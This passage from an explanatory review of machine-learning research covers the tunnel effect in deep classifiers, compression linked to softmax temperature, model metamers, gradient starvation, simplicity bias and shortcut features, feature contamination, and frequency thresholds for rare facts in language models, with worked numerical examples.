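In the first study of the tunnel effect, Masarczyk and colleagues instead used the *numerical rank*, the number of directions whose variance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at one thousandth of the largest variance. Both examples have a numerical rank of 10. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), which analyses measurements of brain connectivity, prefers the effective rank because it needs no threshold and changes smoothly as the variance becomes more concentrated.

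Both measures depend on proportions, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose ten directions each have a variance of 1, and one of them grows to 2,000. The numerical rank drops from 10 to 1 and the effective rank from 10 to 1.04, although the other nine directions have not changed. A fall in rank therefore shows only that some features have become weak relative to the strongest ones. Testing whether those features can still be read requires a probe.

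### The tunnel

Masarczyk and colleagues combined the two kinds of measurement, fitting a linear probe to every layer and computing each layer's numerical rank. They trained mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. One of their networks, VGG-19, is a plain stack of 19 layers, most of which apply small filters across the image.

A probe on layer 7 of VGG-19 already reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. After that layer, the numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes, while the vectors for each class drew closer together and the class clusters moved apart. The researchers named the layers up to the 95% mark the *extractor* and the rest the *tunnel*. A simple network of 13 fully connected layers reached the mark at layer 4, and ResNet-34, whose 34 layers have shortcuts around them, reached it at layer 20.

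The tunnel usually lowers probe accuracy on new classes, though it looks harmless when the classes stay the same. Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by fitting new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. In most cases accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined. The early layers had made the differences between the new classes available, and the later layers removed them, weakened them or made them hard to read linearly.

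Accuracy declined least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The tunnel had preserved the information that distinguishes the CIFAR-10 classes, which was nearly all that was needed to classify STL-10 images.

In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at layer 4, so extra layers only lengthened it. Similarly, VGG-16 and VGG-19 both needed seven layers to reach the 95% mark. This fits the earlier point that adding capacity doesn't make a network keep features that training doesn't reward.

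The compression also starts early in training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 steps. Neural collapse sets in much more slowly, so the tunnel is unlikely to be just a late collapse that spreads backwards from the readout.

### When the tunnel appears and when it doesn't

Modern networks are rarely trained on tiny photographs in ten classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks under more varied conditions and fitted 8,604 linear probes. They trained most of the networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories.

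They also measured the tunnel differently. Masarczyk and colleagues had located its start by the accuracy on familiar classes, which can be misleading. In one of Harun's networks that accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets had been falling since layer 9. Harun and colleagues therefore used only the unfamiliar datasets, and calculated

performance retained = 100 × (accuracy at the last layer before the readout) / (accuracy at the best layer).

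A network whose best layer allows 50% accuracy and whose last layer allows 40% retains 80% of its best accuracy. On average across eight unfamiliar datasets, which included birds, flowers and aircraft, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, which the researchers classed as a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones, and the remaining 4 retained at least 95%, which counted as no tunnel. These totals don't estimate how common tunnels are in practice, because they depend on which networks the team chose to train, and half of the comparisons involved networks without data augmentation.

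The matched comparisons are more useful. The percentages below are comparable only within a row, because each row covers a different set of networks.

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and mirror images of the training photographs | 64% | 78% |
| Training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 36% | 73% |
| Increasing a VGG-type network from 11 to 17 layers | 89% | 69% |
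| Omitting the early steps that shrink the image inside a VGG-type network | 65% | 84% |
| Raising image size from 32 to 224 pixels, ResNet-18 without augmentation | 41% | 81% |
| Raising image size from 32 to 224 pixels, small vision transformer without augmentation | 95% | 64% |

*Augmentation* alters the training images, for example by randomly cropping or mirroring them, while keeping their labels. This adds variety within each class, which probably makes it harder for the network to map the whole class to one point.

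Dividing 10,000 images among 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Neural collapse would lead us to expect this, because ten collapsed classes occupy nine directions and 100 occupy 99. Increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference.

The evidence on resolution is weaker. Harun and colleagues recommend larger images, but by their own standard the average effect on performance retained was small, and from 32 to 64 pixels it was negligible. The average also combines results in opposite directions, as the last two rows of the table show. With augmentation, the same vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, retained over 90% at both sizes. Larger images had a clearer benefit on another of their measures, which combines accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

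One problem with performance retained is that it is a ratio, so it can be high even when accuracy is low. The transformer that retained 95% averaged 32% accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets, while a VGG-type network that retained 86% averaged 42%. The transformer lost little accuracy after its best layer, but accuracy was low even at that layer. A strong tunnel is a sign that the network extracted useful information that then became less accessible. A missing tunnel can mean either that the information stayed accessible or that the network never extracted much.

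Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Six had no tunnel, and the other two, both ResNet-50s, had weak ones. These networks had also been trained with heavier augmentation, and some without labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. But it does show that not all deep networks have tunnels. The team proposed that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until it takes up the whole network.

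The two groups disagree about what the tunnel layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the layers after each task. When they combined the first task's extractor with the second task's tunnel, accuracy on the first task stayed at about 92%. They concluded that the tunnel compresses in much the same way regardless of the task. Harun and colleagues made the same swap with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 64% to 38%. Their tunnel layers had evidently learned something task-specific, so the original conclusion may hold only for small tasks.

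### How softmax temperature drives compression

Data diversity helps to predict where tunnels form, but it doesn't explain how training produces them. Weight decay can't be the whole mechanism, because the fully connected networks in the first tunnel study formed tunnels without it. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, identified another cause in the softmax function, which can include a *temperature* T:

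p(class c) = exp(s_c/T) / Σ_k exp(s_k/T).

With scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, while a temperature of 10 gives 55% and 45%. At a high temperature, an untrained network therefore assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes, and it can become confident only by producing much larger scores. Starting with small scores has the same effect, because the probabilities depend only on s/T, the ratio of score to temperature.

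Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. Scores grow fastest when each layer most stretches the strongest direction in its input, because the stretches then multiply. If eight layers each double one direction and stretch another by a factor of 1.2, the first grows 256-fold and the second about 4-fold.

The researchers observed this kind of alignment in networks trained at high temperature. One direction lined up early, a few others joined it later, and the rest became weak in comparison, so the numerical rank fell. Low rank then makes it difficult for later training to restore the missing directions, because the update to a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the layer's input.

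Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with small initial scores reduced the numerical rank of the final scores from 947 to 128. It also increased the drop in probe accuracy on unfamiliar data between the best layer and the last, from 5% to 22%. On ImageNet-100, the rank fell from 99 to 27 and the drop rose from 5% to 50%. The researchers set the size of the scores themselves, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation across networks that differ in many ways.

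However, the rank of the scores is an imperfect guide to the damage. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rank was 9 in both settings, but the drop in accuracy rose from 29% to 54%. The ten scores don't reflect changes in directions that the readout ignores.

128 directions can separate 1,000 classes, even though full neural collapse would use 999, because softmax only requires the correct score to exceed the others by a wide margin. In fact, two directions are enough for any number of classes. If the classes are arrows spaced evenly around a circle, and the score for each class measures how closely a vector points along its arrow, then an input that points along its own class's arrow gets the highest score for that class. Making the vector longer widens the margin as far as necessary. Masarczyk and colleagues proved that two is the minimum, though the networks they trained stayed well above it.

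The same mechanism may explain why VGG-19 has such a pronounced tunnel. Its initial scores are already small, so it behaves as if it had been trained at a high temperature. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary version lost 58% of its accuracy on unfamiliar data between the best layer and the last, and reducing the initial scores further didn't make this worse. The width of the layers, the choice of initial weights and the placement of steps that rescale the vectors also affect the scores, so engineers can cause compression without changing the temperature.

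### Images that only the network finds equal

A linear probe can only test for a feature that a researcher has already thought of. *Metamers* allow a more open-ended test. In human vision, these are colours that look identical but consist of different wavelengths of light, so they reveal differences that the eye doesn't register. A *model metamer* is an input that produces nearly the same vector in a network as a particular natural image or sound.

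Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made such images from random noise. They chose a photograph and a stage of the network, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of the noise, without changing the network, until that stage responded almost exactly as it did to the photograph. Earlier stages could still respond differently to the two images, but later stages receive their input from the matched stage, so they responded alike too, and the network gave both images the same label.

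The researchers then asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. For ten visual networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers from later stages. At the latest stages they did little better than chance (about 6%), and many of the images looked like noise. Two speech networks gave a similar result when listeners had to identify words. Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers, so training on labels can't be the only cause.

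A good classifier should ignore some differences, such as the lighting or the angle of view, but much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network rather than required by its task. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that networks trained on the same task generally did not recognise each other's metamers, and that one network's metamers were as unrecognisable to other networks as to people. Adversarial training, which adds images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, made the metamers more recognisable, though Feather said the team did not know why.

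Metamers are weaker evidence about failures on real inputs. No camera would produce most of these images, and a network that gives nearly the same vector to a photograph of a bear and a patch of noise may still register every useful difference between two photographs of bears. Because the vectors don't match exactly, the network may also still encode some of the differences between the bear and the noise, but faintly.

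Even so, the metamers show that a network's late layers can respond almost identically to a photograph and to something that people see as noise. The search for tunnels misses this because those layers can still give a probe what it needs to tell unfamiliar birds or flowers apart. The first five visual networks that Feather and colleagues tested were trained on ImageNet-1K, the same training set on which Harun and colleagues found almost no tunnels.

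## When several features would do, which one does the network keep?

Training data often contain more than one feature that predicts the label. Suppose the tumour cells in the hospital's slides are both oddly shaped and unusually crowded, so either property is enough to classify every slide. A network trained on these slides may register shape but barely register crowding. This would matter in a clinic where some tumours have crowded cells of normal shape.

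### How one feature slows the learning of another

The push from each slide shrinks as the network becomes confident of the correct label, and this can hold back a second feature. Take a readout whose score gap in favour of the correct label is m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Here x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly shape and crowding indicate that label, and its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^−m). One training step on one slide changes the weight on crowding by

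Δw₂ = η(1 − p)x₂,

where η is the step size. Let η = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. Before any learning, p = 0.5 and the step is 0.05. If the readout has already learned to use shape, and shape alone gives a gap of 4, then p = 0.982 and the step is only 0.0018, about 28 times smaller. Crowding is as informative as before, but the slide produces little gradient because the network already classifies it correctly.

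The weight still grows, only more slowly. Weight decay then limits how far it can get. With a decay strength of 0.01, growth stops when (1 − p)x₂ = 0.01w₂, which gives these final weights:

| Strength of shape (x₁) | Final weight on crowding |
|---|---|
| 0 (shape says nothing about the label) | 3.36 |
| 1 (as strong as crowding) | 1.96 |
| 3 (three times as strong) | 0.52 |

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, in a setting where frequent features held back less frequent ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and some examples contain both. The proof covers very wide networks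 with two classes, and its "features" are mathematical directions that may not match anything a person would name.

They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, a straight line could just barely separate the groups, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

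A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in training but not under other conditions. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network could learn chess from the book or just learn to follow the arrows. In their view, the harm comes from having no further incentive to learn chess, not from learning to follow the arrows in itself.

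They tested this idea on coloured images of handwritten digits. In training, colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of images and digit shape in 75%. In the test images, colour matched only 10% of the time, and an ordinary network scored 23.7%. The researchers then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large scores, which keeps 1 − p from shrinking towards zero. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the maximum of 75%. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape.

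The experiment shows that the network could have learned shape from the same images. It is weaker evidence that starvation caused the original failure, because colour was the better predictor in training. The researchers also used the test images to tune the penalty.

### Which feature gets ahead

Gradient starvation explains why a network has trouble learning a second feature, but not which feature it learns first. Part of the answer is *simplicity bias*, training's tendency to find simple rules when complicated ones would also work. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary based on it needs to separate the classes. A feature that separates them with a single threshold is simpler than one whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands.

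In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard networks classified these images perfectly. Shuffling the photographs between images did not affect the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

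Simplicity bias can even reduce accuracy on familiar data. Shah and colleagues built another dataset in which a simple feature could predict 95% of the labels and each of several complex features could predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, although similar networks reached 100% once the researchers removed that feature. Starvation could still explain this result. The networks got at least 98% of their training examples right, so they had probably memorised most of the ones that the simple feature gets wrong. Those examples would then have stopped producing the large gradients that could push the networks towards the complex features.

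A feature may be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They generated inputs from two features, one matching the label 90% of the time and the other 85%, and made the less reliable one 64 times as large. Networks depended on the larger feature far more than the best possible classifier would. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear models showed little.

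Size had a similar effect in images. When a circle and a square both indicated the label through their colour, ResNet-18 depended too heavily on the circle if it was larger, even when the square was more reliable. This may help explain why classifiers often use the background of a photograph instead of the object.

The two properties are hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label.

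The networks in the digit-and-photograph test ignored the photographs entirely, but that is an extreme case because the digit alone predicted the label in every example. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features stay useful to the network when simple ones predict the label only in certain subgroups. Gradient starvation would predict this, since examples outside those subgroups keep producing large gradients.

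Which feature a network keeps also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to writing the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, so that correcting its errors takes an average of 0.47 bits per example, and a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. The perfect rule gives a shorter message once there are more than about 2,130 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts. More data can therefore displace an imperfect shortcut, but it can also favor learning complex cues that are themselves unreliable. If a shortcut is right on every training example, more data of the same kind won't displace it, because there are no errors to correct.

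### Does training strengthen useful features or weaken the others?

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify one of these properties and fitted linear probes for all three before and after training.

Probes could read every property well above chance from the networks' upper layers, even when the weights were random. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. Training made the target property easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at its maximum. The other two properties became harder to read than before training, but stayed above chance.

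The researchers then made two properties each predict the label perfectly. After training, one property was always much more readable than the other: colour when paired with shape, and shape when paired with texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks, so a quick test before training gave a good indication of the outcome. In some layers, the less readable property was even harder to read than it had been before training, even though it also predicted every label.

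In a further test, each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. One linear layer could compute an easy feature from the first half, while a difficult feature in the second half required a non-linear combination of digits. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already depended more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

Probes could reliably read the difficult feature only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. A probe could still read a single input digit with about 80% accuracy from a half that no longer predicted the label. The network had therefore kept some of the information needed to compute the difficult feature without computing it.

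### Equal roles, unequal strength

In those experiments, features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. They trained a network to output an easy feature, the value of one input digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly. The researchers measured a feature's strength by how much of the variation in the vectors its value explains.

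The easy feature explained over 50% of the variation just before the output, and the hard one about 5%. Part of this gap arose because the network learned the easy feature much sooner. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its effects over more directions. After the researchers allowed for both causes, the gap disappeared.

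Features present in 10% of the examples were also weaker than equally difficult features present in 50%, though the network's output was perfect for all of them. Some of this difference may come from how variance is calculated. A feature that shifts the vector by a fixed amount contributes variance in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of examples that have it. This product is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, so the rarer feature contributes less variance even if the network encodes both equally clearly.

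These biases have exceptions. ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour sooner. Small networks trained for a very long time slightly favoured the hard feature under one combination of optimiser and *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that a feature's strength is therefore a poor guide to what a network computes. A plot of the two strongest directions in the vectors shows only the easy feature, so a researcher might conclude that the network computes nothing else. In the 2024 study, keeping only those two directions left the network's output perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one.

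Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. A network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. An extreme case is *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, so every step can be correct while the intermediate values look meaningless. It is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues use it only to show what is possible. They still consider analysing representations useful, but doubt that this alone can give a complete account.

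### Four tasks and two features

Selecting one feature can cause a failure even when the training data include the later task. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, show this with an encoder that can compute two numbers, φ₁ and φ₂, and may keep either or both. Four tasks contain the same four inputs in different proportions:

| Input (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
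|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (−1, 0) | + | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each task is easy on its own. A threshold on φ₁ solves tasks 1 and 2, and a threshold on φ₂ solves tasks 3 and 4.

If one network is trained on a mixture of 30% task 1, 20% task 2 and 25% each of tasks 3 and 4, the four inputs make up 27.5%, 22.5%, 25% and 25% of the data, in the order of the table. No linear readout can classify all four correctly. A linear readout's score has the form w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + b, and it averages b over the two positive inputs and also over the two negative ones. Classifying all four correctly would therefore require b to be both above and below zero.

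The best linear readout classifies three inputs correctly and misclassifies the rarest, (−1, 0). It can do this by outputting "+" whenever φ₁ exceeds 1/2, without using φ₂. If the encoder drops whatever the readout doesn't need, it keeps only φ₁. A new linear readout can still solve tasks 1 and 2. In task 3, however, the positive inputs have φ₁ = 1 or −1 and the negative ones have φ₁ = 0, so a single threshold gets at most 75% right. Task 4 has the same problem. With different input proportions, the encoder would keep φ₂ and fail on tasks 1 and 2 instead.

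The example depends on the readout being linear. A readout that ignored the sign of φ₁ would solve all four tasks, because φ₁ is 1 or −1 for every positive input and 0 for every negative one. So the encoder keeps all the information about the label, but in a form that a linear readout can't fully use. Yang and colleagues argue that assuming a linear readout is realistic when adapting a network with a small dataset, because the weights change so little that the result resembles a new linear readout. Longer retraining could change the weights enough to avoid this restriction.

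Another assumption is that training has a *sparsity bias*, a tendency to discard features that do not reduce the error further. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, tested one source of this bias by training ResNet-18 without weight decay. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, removing weight decay lowered accuracy on that dataset from 94.9% to 91.4% but raised a linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 29.2% to 49.7%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, the probe improved by only 3 points. Weight decay can therefore make a representation less useful for new tasks, but how much depends on the training data.

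The example also requires a network that still makes mistakes on its training data, because one that classified all four inputs correctly would already have solved all four tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network with no training error would learn every feature. The digit-and-photograph experiment contradicts this, since those networks made no mistakes and still ignored the photographs. A network with no training error can solve the tasks in its training mixture, but it may fail on a new task that needs a different feature.

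Evidence from large models is less direct. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison on genetic sequences in which models trained directly for each task averaged 0.761, while the best model pretrained on broad genomic data averaged 0.725. Features missing from the pretrained model could explain the difference, but the models also differed in design and training.

### Combining separately trained networks

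If one training run keeps only some of the useful features, different runs may keep different ones. Zhang and Bottou trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights and the order of the images. They joined the copies' vectors end to end and fitted a linear probe to the longer vector. Each network in the table below has about 94 million weights. The iNaturalist images show plant and animal species.

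| Network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wider ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained jointly | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

A network of four separately trained parts did little better than the wider network on ImageNet but beat it by about 9 points on iNaturalist. About half of the iNaturalist gain came from dividing the network into four parts, since the jointly trained version with the same design gained that much too, and the other half came from training the parts separately. In joint training, a part gets little gradient for a feature that another part has already made unnecessary.

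Yang and colleagues later showed that the method doesn't have to use more compute in training. They compared one ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps with four trained for 100,000 steps each. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, at 78.4% and 78.3%. On iNaturalist, accuracy rose from 33.7% with one network to 42.9% with four, which they report as a 9% transfer gain, meaning percentage points. Five networks, trained for 80,000 steps each, reached 46.2%.

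This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having different features. The combined vector is four times as long, which gives the probe more inputs, and shorter training may itself leave each network less compressed. Using four networks also takes about four times as much computing as using one.

The method helps only if the runs keep different features. When Shah and colleagues combined separately trained networks on their synthetic data, the combination still ignored every complex feature. The method would also fail in the four-task example if every copy reached the best solution. The proportions of the mixture determine which feature is unnecessary, so all the copies would keep φ₁. The gains on photographs suggest that in real training, chance has more effect on which features a run keeps. Hermann and Lampinen found that representations varied more between runs when the task depended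 on a difficult feature, so combining runs may help most with features of intermediate difficulty, which some runs learn and others miss.

### Features that do not predict the label

Networks also learn features that do not help with the task at all. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) analysed a case with *core* features, which always predict the label, and *background* features, which are unrelated to it. The network gave weight to the background features even though the core features were sufficient for perfect predictions.

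The cause is the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative total. During training, each hidden unit comes to respond mainly to one class. Suppose a unit responds to every tumour slide but to only one healthy slide in ten, and that brightness averages 0.5 in both classes. Tumour slides push the unit's weight on brightness up in proportion to 0.5. Healthy slides push it down only when the unit responds, so their push is proportional to 0.05. The weight therefore grows, even though brightness is unrelated to the label. In a linear network, every unit responds to every slide, so the two pushes cancel.

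This does no harm while brightness stays in its usual range. If the slides become much darker, the unit's total may drop below zero. If it does, the unit outputs nothing, and its information about cell shape is lost too. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained in this setting has almost no error on familiar data but substantial error after the background shifts, even with weight decay. Linear networks did not accumulate the background features.

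The calculation requires only that the background feature have a nonzero average, so it may apply to a stain that never varies. That would explain how a new stain could change the output while cell shape stayed the same.

The evidence for larger networks is suggestive. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the vectors of CLIP, a family of image models that handle many distribution shifts well. The copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar images, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP. Shortcuts in CLIP's vectors can't easily explain the shortfall, because they should affect the original and the copy alike. The copies' units responded selectively to a few classes, as the theory requires, but this doesn't prove that contamination caused the failures.

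So a trained network can lose a feature that would have predicted every label and become more sensitive to one that predicts nothing. An ideal information-bottleneck encoder, by contrast, would use no bits to represent brightness. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on more diverse data still represent such background features, but more linearly, which would make it easier for a readout to separate them from the core features. Their evidence is still preliminary.

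## Why are rare inputs under-represented?

In the four-task example, the model left out a feature because another feature served the training mixture better. A model can also leave out a rare feature, such as the rare cell, even when no other feature serves the same purpose. Training lowers the *average* loss, and a cell that appears on one slide in 10,000 barely affects that average.

### What a rare feature is worth

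Suppose a network has a limited amount of capacity to divide among features. What each unit of capacity gains by going to a particular feature is

value per unit = (frequency × loss saved when the feature appears) / capacity used.

Suppose a common feature appears in 1 input in 10 and reduces loss by 0.5 bits each time, while a rare one appears in 1 input in 10,000 and reduces loss by 5 bits. Each takes up 10 units of capacity. The common feature reduces average loss by 0.1 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.005 bits per unit of capacity, and the rare one by 0.00005. The common feature reduces average loss 100 times as much per unit, although the rare one reduces loss ten times as much when it appears.

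A network with room for only one of the two features should keep the common one. Omitting the rare feature then loses an average of just 0.0005 bits per input. If the rare feature later becomes as common as the other, it is worth ten times as much per unit as the other, and omitting it loses 0.5 bits per input, a thousand times as much as before. The two features are equally valuable when the rare one appears in 1 input in 100.

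For the same reason, the best rate-distortion code gave no bits to features with little variance. With 20 units the network could keep both features, but only if no third feature was more valuable per unit. Real data contain many features, so a rare one has to be more valuable per unit than the least valuable feature the network would otherwise keep. A larger network has room for less valuable features, so a rare feature doesn't need to be as valuable to be kept.

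### Biographies that a network met 3,000 times

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such a bar in language models, which learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). They wrote biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because these details were random, a network could not predict them from anything else it had learned. Each time a biography came up in training, they reordered and reworded its sentences.

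The researchers mixed the biographies with ordinary web text in varying proportions. To test recall, they gave the trained network the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it produced exactly the right ending.

A network with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of their facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training data. Recall improved steadily only once that share passed 30%. A network with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at a share of 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%. Network size had a similar effect. At a fixed share, recall stayed near zero in small networks and rose rapidly above 60% once the network was large enough.

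More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the 70-million-weight network for 16 times as long, showing it each biography about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero.

If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the biographies' share of the training data would double the training needed. That was roughly true for shares above 40%, but below that the training needed rose much faster. At a 25% share, the small network took more than twice as long to reach 40% recall as an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares had predicted. No finite experiment can show that the network would never learn the biographies, but learning them would take too long to be practical.

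Strict scoring doesn't explain the jump either. The same jump appeared in the loss on held-out text, which would reflect even a small increase in the probability the model gives the right answer.

### The knapsack account

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the network to someone packing a knapsack of limited size. If you can cut the items into pieces, the best method is to pack the item with the highest value per unit of space first, then the next highest, until the knapsack is full.

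All the invented facts are equally common, so each bit of capacity spent on them brings the same return, r × p. Here r is the biographies' share of the data and p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. The returns from web text diminish instead. The first units of capacity capture very common patterns, and later units capture rarer ones. If the avoidable loss on web text falls with capacity M as A × M^(−α), one more unit of capacity saves about

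A × α × M^(−α−1).

A small network always gains more by using its next unit of capacity for web text than for facts from the biographies. As the network grows, the gain from web text shrinks until, at a threshold size, it drops below the gain from the facts. Every further unit then goes to the facts until the network has stored them all, which is why recall rises so abruptly. Below the threshold, a network can store none of the biographies even when it has enough capacity for all of them.

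The theory also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a network can learn a single fact should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the network's size. Gu and colleagues used the loss on web text to estimate α at 0.283, which gives an exponent of 1.283. They then trained networks on 10,000 biographies whose frequencies varied widely, and recorded the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that a network ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

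The match is good for such a simple theory, but the theory assumes that training makes the best possible use of the network's capacity. Real training may not, and the experiments can't easily distinguish a network that has allocated its capacity well from one that learns rare facts extremely slowly.

The effect isn't limited to facts. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. The network's ability to calculate slopes also appeared suddenly as they increased its size or the share of mathematical text.

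### Learning more by removing facts

If recall depends on how often each fact appears, deleting some facts should help the network learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-weight network and 1.28 million biographies. With the full set, recall was near zero even when biographies made up 30% of the training data, a share that had already begun to harm the network's general abilities. Keeping a random quarter of the biographies raised accuracy to 24%, keeping half raised it to 37%, and keeping 56% raised it to 40%. At 62.5%, accuracy fell back to almost nothing because each biography had again become too rare.

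Their other remedy was to state the facts more briefly. To real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, they added compact entries that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. A short entry takes fewer tokens, so each fact can appear more often without increasing the biographies' total share. Adding compact entries equal to 10% of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact and quadrupled the number of facts learned. At 30%, the frequency roughly tripled and the number of facts learned rose about twentyfold.

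Both remedies depend on someone knowing in advance which rare facts matter. Deletion also means the network never sees the deleted facts. It would be a poor choice for a hospital with five slides of the rare cell, though deleting some of the other slides would make the cell more frequent.

### Concept frequency in web-trained models

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets how often each concept appears in the training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from images and captions on the web. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models on those concepts. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of frequency. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds a certain number of points, adding the same number again requires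 going from 1,000 to 10,000.

This is a correlation, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. For example, two obscure species of bird are difficult to tell apart even for someone who has seen many of both. Gu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of causation because they used equally difficult invented facts and varied only their frequency.

Gu and colleagues also looked for thresholds in existing language models, using 14,000 questions based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used visits to the corresponding Wikipedia page as a stand-in. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models generally had lower thresholds, and the relationship was close to a power law,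 as the theory predicts. Its steepness varied between families, which differ in design and training data.

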